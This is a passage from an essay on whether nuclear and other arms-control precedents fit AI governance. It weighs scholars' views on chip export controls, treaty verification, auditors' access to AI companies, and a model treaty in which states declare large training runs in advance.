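Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) conclude in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that restraint has to begin before there is a treaty, and that developers must take part. AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and restraint may achieve little once a model is in wide use. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the three work, brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies together in California. The organisers later published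 seven principles on nuclear and biological risks, one of which is that developers should help govern risks in advance.

Several leading companies have endorsed the process. But the principles do not provide for inspectors, and the companies that attend such meetings are probably the easiest to persuade. Shaw and colleagues note that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

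### Whether arms control is a useful precedent

Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control for AI is a category error, because one model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help biologists design proteins on the same day "with no inspectable change in inventory". The invented run supports them on this point, since the model's purpose could change without any visible change to the data centre.

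Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they say that computing time and electricity cannot be inspected or capped either. They also want the United States to deny advanced chips to China and its allies, which requires somebody to know where the chips are. They admit that the present controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Such leaks would also weaken a treaty, but they are a reason to track chips better under either policy.

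Dodge and Hochberg also point to the poor Soviet and Russian record of compliance, and expect China to cheat while American law holds the United States to its commitments. The 9M729 case fits their argument well, but Krasnoyarsk fits it only in part, because the United States found the radar before it could operate and the Soviet Union eventually demolished it. Export controls, their alternative, may limit how many chips a rival buys, but they don't reveal what it is doing with the ones it has.

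*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the system limiting the spread of nuclear weapons works as a cartel, because its members control the uranium and plutonium that others need, and that AI has no equivalent material. Smugglers can move chips, competitors can learn to make them, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

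Their objection applies less to the ABM and INF treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union already had the technology, and neither treaty depended on keeping it from the other side. Standards bodies work best when members want to meet the standard. They could help two governments agree on how to test the drug discovery model, but they would not help much if one government was hiding a second version.

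People who cite arms control as a precedent mostly rely on counting hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker as saying that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would fall to levels "successfully managed in nuclear arms control". It adds that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, treats the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents. Both treaties have a standing international inspectorate, which the ABM and INF treaties lacked.

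Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think that the United States and China could start a slowdown without new technology by giving auditors full access to major AI companies. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the July 2026 appeal for tools to pace AI. Full access might well reveal a military customer for the drug discovery model. It would also show auditors many of the company's secrets, so the governments would have to accept much of what they usually call spying.

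Other writers expect less from governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange technical practices without negotiating an arms-control-style deal, and to include technical experts in their delegations. Such talks could improve the tests for dangerous abilities, but nobody would have to submit a model for testing. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks arms control may be imperative for AI but will be hard to achieve.

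Hatz defends the comparison more modestly, arguing that nuclear history can provide concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even though AI is a very different technology. She cites Hickey's argument, drawn from the INF Treaty, that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. It seems right to use the Krasnoyarsk dispute in the same way, because it shows that a finding of violation can depend on whether a permitted purpose has to be the only one.

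The precedents also show how governments handle doubt. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could assume the conditions most favourable to cheating and call the whole treaty unverifiable. An opponent of an AI treaty could make the same argument about training a model using the twenty small sites. Engineers can estimate how hard that would be, but governments have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

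Daley considers the comparison methodological rather than strategic. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has less reason to accept limits, or even to let a rival see how far ahead it is.

Daley's own model treaty would therefore let the United States and China train whatever they liked, provided they declared large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The drug discovery run would be lawful once the state had declared it and admitted the monitors, whatever the model was for. The rival would know that a large new model was coming and have some time to prepare. He thinks both countries might want this warning as long as neither expects a small lead to last.
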